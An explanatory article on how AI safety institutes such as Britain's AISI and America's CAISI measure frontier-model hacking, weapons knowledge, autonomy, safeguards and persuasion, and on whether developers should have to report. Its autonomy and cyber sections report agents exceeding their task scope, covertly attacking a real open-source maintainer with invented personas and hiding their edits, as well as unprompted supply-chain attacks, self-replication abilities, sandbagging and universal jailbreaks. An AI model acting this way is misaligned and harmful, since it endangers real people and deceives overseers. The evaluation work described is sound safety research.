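# Compulsory government monitoring of frontier AI capability: what AI safety institutes measure and whether developers should have to report

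## What government monitoring of AI capability is, and who does it

Government monitoring of AI capability is the repeated measurement, by or for a state, of what successive AI models can do. It focuses on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or acting for long periods without human direction. Since November 2023, at least ten governments, counting the European Union as one, have set up technical bodies to do this, usually called AI safety institutes. The two best known, in Britain and the United States, test models by agreement with the companies that build them. The EU and some American states have begun to require reports by law.

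### Why abilities have to be tested

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Developers train these models rather than programming them task by task. A developer picks a network design, gathers data and pays for a great deal of computing time, and training then adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network does well on its training tasks. The resulting skills are spread across the weights in a form that nobody can yet read reliably. Even an engineer who knows a model's size and training data therefore has to test it to learn whether it can, for example, find an unknown flaw in a web browser.

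A model's measured capability depends on how hard the tester tries to bring it out. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes the prompts, software tools and computing power a tester uses. A low score can mean that the model is weak, that the tester made too little effort, or that the model refused. Developers add safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, to stop models from giving dangerous help. A tester who wants to know what a model could do if those safeguards failed needs a version without them. CAISI, the American testing body, said in May 2026 that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

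Agents, meaning models that carry out many steps on their own, are even harder to measure. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent asked to book a flight. He said older methods check only whether it booked the right one, and would miss a serious mistake made along the way.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. A model can start to matter before release, though, because the developer can use it within the company first, which is called internal deployment. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

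### Five duties that often go under one name

People who call for "oversight" of AI may mean any of five legal duties, which differ in what a developer must hand over and who decides what happens next.

A duty to report facts requires a developer to tell the government specified details about a model: that it exists, how much computing went into it, what the company's own tests found, and what precautions are in place. The duty often begins at a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. The government receives the company's own account, so it cannot tell whether the company tested well unless it has another source of information.

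A duty to report incidents applies once something has happened, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's escape from its test environment. A close parallel in cybersecurity law is the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Incident reports are good evidence of what has gone wrong, but they come too late to measure what a new model could do.

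Under a duty to submit to tests, the developer must give the government, or a body the government approves, access to the model so that it can test the model's capabilities directly. The Associated Press compared this to car safety, where the American road-safety agency crash-tests vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. But American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets those standards, and they need no federal approval before selling it.

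An audit checks whether a company followed its own safety policy, whether its security controls work, and whether its published claims match its records. It is no substitute for testing the model, because a carefully run company can pass an audit and still own a model that is very good at hacking. Some proposals would assign audits to independent verifiers, private bodies approved by a government to check developers' safety claims. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that in September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies accepted outside audits as part of voluntary commitments made at the White House.

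Requiring permission to release is the strongest of the five, since it gives the state a veto, as it has over medicines. The United States has no standing licence for frontier AI, but in 2026 the federal government twice acted as though it did. It used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence, and the decision resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president. A government can evidently stop a release without a settled procedure for measuring the model's capability.

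A state could also insist on testing every frontier model while leaving each release to the developer's judgment, so an objection to licensing is not in itself an objection to testing. Compulsory reporting requires developers only to provide information, and someone can favour it without favouring government access to models.

### From Bletchley to a measurement network

The first AI safety institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government founded in Britain in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That autumn Sunak argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework", and at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards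 agency. Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network.

Both founding institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February, Keir Starmer's government renamed the British body the AI Security Institute (AISI) and focused it on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took the change to mean that the institute would no longer prioritize algorithmic bias and freedom of speech. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a release from regulation, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp departure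 from the Biden years. The technical work changed less than the rhetoric suggested. Lutnick's list of tasks still included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with cyber, biological and chemical risks named first. The list added searching for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and resisting foreign regulation of American ones.

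The network also changed its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as coordinator. Its members work on shared testing methods. In July 2025, for example, they ran a joint exercise on how to test agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks. Each institute depends on its own government for funding and access to models, and membership in the network does not give it a right to inspect a model.

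### The British institute

The stated purpose of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff, recruited from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories, and its AI Security Institute trends report calls it the largest government team in the world devoted to AI safety and security research. AISI tests models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments, and studies both the dangers of AI and possible remedies. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told Parliament in December 2025 that the institute's role was to build an evidence base on the risks of models behaving in unintended ways, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary answers.

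AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister, abolished the department and divided its work. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), summarising the official statement, said more loosely that AI policy and "engagement with" the institute would go there. Other accounts place AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. These accounts are consistent, because the new office contains the core functions of the Cabinet Office along with Number 10 and an AI Taskforce, as the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* explained. The Cabinet Office also announced a change in AISI's leadership in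 September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November, the institute's website still named DSIT in the footer beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but gave it no new legal powers. It has no regulatory authority and cannot order a company to hand over a model, but it does have influence. Transformer found that AISI contributes to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. It also found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none.

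### The American centre

CAISI has a broad brief but a small staff, less than a third the size of AISI's according to Transformer. The Commerce Department made it industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government who may take part in evaluations. Its agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings. Transformer judged its technical talent to be among the strongest in Washington, but added that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to it.

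The executive branch has been able to change the centre easily. The institute began under an executive order of President Biden's, which President Trump revoked in his first week back in office. It survived, and a departmental announcement later gave it its new name and mission. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre will now soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being near the president could bring it prominence and money. Both could happen. The end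 of publication matters more to outsiders, because they can no longer see what the centre measures or how well.

The administration renamed the centre again in October 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order in late September had directed federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which it provisionally defined as the same technologies. Nearly everything written about the centre before then uses the name CAISI.

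### The EU AI Office and the other institutes

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, belongs to the same network but also enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and seek fines. A company can legally turn AISI away, but it may break the law if it refuses a lawful demand from the AI Office.

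Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have institutes too, most of them within a ministry, a public research body or a university. They tend to be small; Japan's employs about 23 people. Kenya has joined the network but has not yet described an institute of its own.

None of these countries is home to as many frontier developers as the United States, which can limit their access to new models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AISI access, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep other new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test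 latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AISI thought it possible, though not certain, that AI capabilities would outpace people's ability to oversee and control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He wanted an international agreement under which developers would disclose known risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check on them. In the meantime he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. Companies may decline that help, which raises the question of whether developers should be obliged to let governments see what their models can do.

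## How institutes measure hacking ability

Governments measure hacking more thoroughly than any other dangerous ability of AI models, partly because hacking is easy to score. A tester can build a network that nobody depends on, let a model attack it, and check automatically whether the model got in. Security professionals can attempt the same tasks, so testers can compare the model's performance with theirs. AISI says it chooses tasks, times human experts on them, gives the model tools and a budget, scores repeated runs, and fits a trend to the results of successive models.

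### Single-skill challenges

AISI's simplest tests are self-contained exercises that each call for a particular skill. A model might have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, or find and exploit a weakness in a website. Some follow the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which players prove they have solved an exercise by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, groups the tasks into four levels of difficulty. Apprentice-level tasks need less than a year of professional experience, and expert-level tasks typically need more than ten.

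AISI then records how long each task takes a person. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, it used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. The longest task takes a person about 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few actual timings for those.

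The model attempts the task through a scaffold, a program that lets it type commands, read the results and decide what to do next. When AISI measures trends, it allows the model 2.5 million tokens per task, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI knows that this low limit understates what the models can do, but without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate where their ability runs out. In its larger simulations it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks that performance would probably still improve with more. The trend figures therefore show how fast models improve on a fixed, modest token budget, and a well-funded attacker could get more out of the same model.

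The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually runs each task ten times and records the share of successes, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI reported that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. Progress on expert-level tasks was faster. No model could complete one before April 2025, and a year later AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

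### The time horizon

A success rate depends heavily on which tasks the tester happened to choose. The time horizon is an attempt at a more meaningful unit: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method, and AISI adopted it for its trends report. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to a model's successes and failures. The curve gives the probability P that the model completes a task that takes a human expert t minutes:

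P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The method uses logarithms because it treats an increase from 10 to 20 minutes as the same increase in difficulty as one from five to ten hours.

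Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × 2^(−1.39/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope β of 0.7, its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes.

AISI does not explain why its 2026 figures focus on an 80% success rate when its trends report used 50%. The higher rate has practical advantages. An intrusion usually takes several steps, and an attacker who succeeds half the time at each of five independent steps completes all five about 3% of the time, compared with 33% at 80% per step. The 80% horizon is also shorter, so it stays within the range of the available tasks for longer as models improve. The choice seems to have made little difference to the measured speed of progress, since AISI's November 2025 estimate was the same at both success rates.

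A time horizon also applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks similar to AISI's own, with 2.5 million tokens per task. The model might still fail at some 16-minute jobs in a security team, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, even though they easily complete others that people find hard.

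### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date and reports its doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. The later estimate counts from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours at the slower rate and to about 34 hours at the faster one.

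Both estimates rest on a small number of models. When AISI recalculated the February result leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Researchers outside government have also found an acceleration. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's own results on software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking.

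| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking since late 2024, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR data, software since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The exact rate is uncertain, but all the recent estimates are between four and six months. They all use METR's basic method, though, so any fault in it would affect all of them.

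AISI's tasks then became too easy to measure two models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the last one every time once AISI lifted the limit. A logistic curve can locate the task length at which success drops only if a model fails some of the long tasks, and these two almost never did. AISI could tell that both were well above its trend, but not how far above, or whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

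### Cyber ranges

A model that can perform individual hacking tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. AISI tests for this with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which each step of an attack depends on earlier ones. The best known is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a fictional company that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

The model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database using standard security tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones for scoring, so a model that gets only halfway still earns credit. Because a run can be far longer than the model's working memory, the software condenses earlier parts of the record as it goes.

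In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The following month, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain much of that difference. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

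Mythos Preview improved between two AISI tests without a new model release, so a government that tests each model only once, shortly before launch, may have an out-of-date measurement within weeks.

Both ranges were small, had nobody defending them, and started the model with a foothold inside the network, all of which made them easier targets. AISI began building harder ones.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

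The tests themselves became a source of risk over the summer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents internet access during a cyber challenge because a real attacker would have it. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 of those runs an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its misuse filters.

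AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring test runs in real time, reassessed how its tests were designed and resumed most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing that month, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the eventual victims already trust. The simulated targets were maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Time horizons and range scores measure what a model can do when told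 to attack, whereas this test measured what Astra did without being told. A model could score high on one kind of measure and low on the other.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The model has to gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company's network. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range's security controls as stronger than those of The Last Ones. AISI worked on the range for five months with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, helped review the design.

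GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Only speed and cost separate the two Astra models. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said that he and his colleagues had expected the range to hold for much longer.

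AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching it, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A wrongly configured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, Help Net Security explained. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI accepted that they had in effect started from inside. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test both starting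 positions in the next version, and that it ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

AISI nevertheless called its findings conservative, "a floor, not a ceiling", in a passage quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable claim about the models' ability, because a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide could all bring out more. But the findings don't set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against real companies, many of which have people watching for intruders. Real networks can also be easier targets, though, because many lack the defences AISI built in.

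Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made a similar distinction in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security reported his view that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

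The result also served as an outside check on OpenAI's own assessment. The company had rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking under its safety rules, and AISI said its findings supported the rating, Constantin reported.

### What CAISI publishes, and the lag of open models

CAISI, the American centre, publishes much less of its cyber work. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it published joint pre-deployment evaluations with AISI of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 the two institutes released a preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI, they found that it trailed the leading closed American models. AISI published the assessment on its website a month after the Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Comparing one foreign model with its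 American rivals does not show outsiders how quickly the American models are improving.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The lag between closed and open models determines how much warning a test of a closed model gives before anyone can download a model with similar ability. In mid-2026 AISI found that two other Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Using an estimate of four to six months, Haigh expected open models with hacking ability comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

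## What else institutes measure: weapons knowledge, autonomy, safeguards and persuasion

Institutes have no test for biological weapons as direct as a simulated break-in. Nobody can lawfully build such a weapon to see whether a model helps, and much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work that a chatbot cannot do. Institutes therefore test abilities that would come before the harm, such as knowing the science and giving sound advice. They test a model's ability to escape human control in a similar way. They can measure persuasion directly, by testing its effect on volunteers.

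### Knowledge of biology and chemistry

AISI has two private sets of questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, with more than 280 questions in each. The questions are open-ended and cover experimental design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or similar professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models did much worse than the experts in 2022 and overtook them in early 2024. By 2025, AISI found, the best biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', or roughly 61%.

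The gap was wider on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the biologists, who got 44%. AISI uses other language models to mark these answers and is still working out how to check their marking.

AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. It scores each one out of ten for feasibility, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. In another test, people without a scientific background wrote a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet. The difference in success rates is smaller than that. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example,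 54% of the AI group would have.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to real laboratory work. Active Site, an American research group, ran the trial. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers.

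In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet alone. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance easily explains.

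There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so the models may have given no help at all or quite a lot.

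The trial was too small to settle the matter, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But they would probably have noticed an effect as large as the one in AISI's protocol test. With odds of finishing 4.7 times the internet group's, about a quarter of the AI group would have finished. The two studies set different tasks, but together they suggest that most of the difficulty remains even with a good written plan.

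Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why text scores and laboratory results can differ. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

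AISI's unpublished laboratory studies are more worrying. AISI reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task. AISI gave too few details for outsiders to work out why the results differ.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. UK AISI's newer work has moved towards specialised AI tools for biology. In October 2026 it tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information, which would make it harder for developers to restrict who can use them. It also studied protein models that anyone can download, and found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard but that further training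 might undo it.

### Acting without supervision

AISI's autonomy tests include software tasks. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of those that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 the best models completed more than 40%.

A more specific worry is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto computers that its developer does not control. AISI breaks this into tasks such as obtaining a model's weights, passing a bank's identity checks, buying computing time, and setting up a copy that keeps running. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

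This steep rise does not mean a model has a 60% chance of copying itself across the internet, because the tasks are simplified and a model in a real attempt would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It published no human baseline for these tasks.

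AISI also looks for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for cases where a model that hadn't been told to sandbag reasoned in writing about doing so. It found none, but a model might sandbag without writing down its reasons.

The July 2026 incident, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during a cyber test, gave UK AISI some evidence of what models might do unprompted. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes most of the actions as part of one sustained effort by an agent running on Mythos 5. The agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer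 refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's figures imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one such action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs were not independent, so these figures do not show how often either model would misbehave on its own. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

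The test conditions also encouraged the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do with their internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. But agents also went beyond the scope of their task in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Even so, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

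AISI discovered and disclosed this incident itself, which did some damage to its own reputation. The incident is therefore hard to explain as a stunt to show off a developer's products, which is what some commentators suspected the recent incidents were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and shut the tests down within about an hour.

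### How long safeguards hold

AISI measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long an expert needs to defeat them. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many requests the model is supposed to refuse. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested.

The attacks had become harder to find for the best-defended systems. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biology is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Safeguards on other recent systems, and against other kinds of request, failed much faster.

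Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack across the models in a public attack competition, so a more capable model is not automatically a safer one. AISI concluded that the developer's effort matters most. Developers can also fix the vulnerabilities that testers find. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, said that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens. But developers cannot fix an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can cheaply make it stop refusing harmful requests.

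Expert hours are an imperfect measure, however. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a count of human hours may now overstate how well a system is protected. A successful jailbreak also doesn't show that the model's answer is correct or that a novice could use it, which matters given how Hong's participants fared with the filters off.

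### Persuading people

AISI's largest persuasion study, published in the journal *Science* in December 2025, had more than 76,000 participants. It found that larger models were more persuasive, and that training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did. The same changes often made models less accurate.

In June 2026, researchers from AISI, Oxford and two other universities compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win cash prizes. The debaters among them had all reached at least the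 semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and were paid for time to prepare.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

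Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by about 4 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information, about 37 checkable claims per conversation versus 12 when they slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A model's measured persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on how quickly and how much its operator lets it write.

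In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. One conversation is unlikely to decide how someone votes the following year, but one shortly before an election, or repeated conversations, could matter more. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that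 long.

A model that can persuade people of falsehoods doesn't necessarily do so in everyday use. AISI found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot became better informed by almost the same amount as people who searched the internet.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations since 2025 have focused on Chinese models, and comparing countries is part of their purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the centre's tasks include assessing the state of international competition.

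In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model was ahead on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

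These facts are useful to any company choosing a model. Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded more broadly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The evaluation supports the claim of dominance for the models it covered, but whether relying on a foreign model is dangerous also depends on how the buyer uses it and what protections the buyer adds.

Later evaluations followed a similar pattern. In November, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a broad set of tests. AISI's estimate of four to seven months included the same model but covered only hacking, so the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of test. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) also reported the developer's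 revenue and stock-market value, which don't measure what the model can do.

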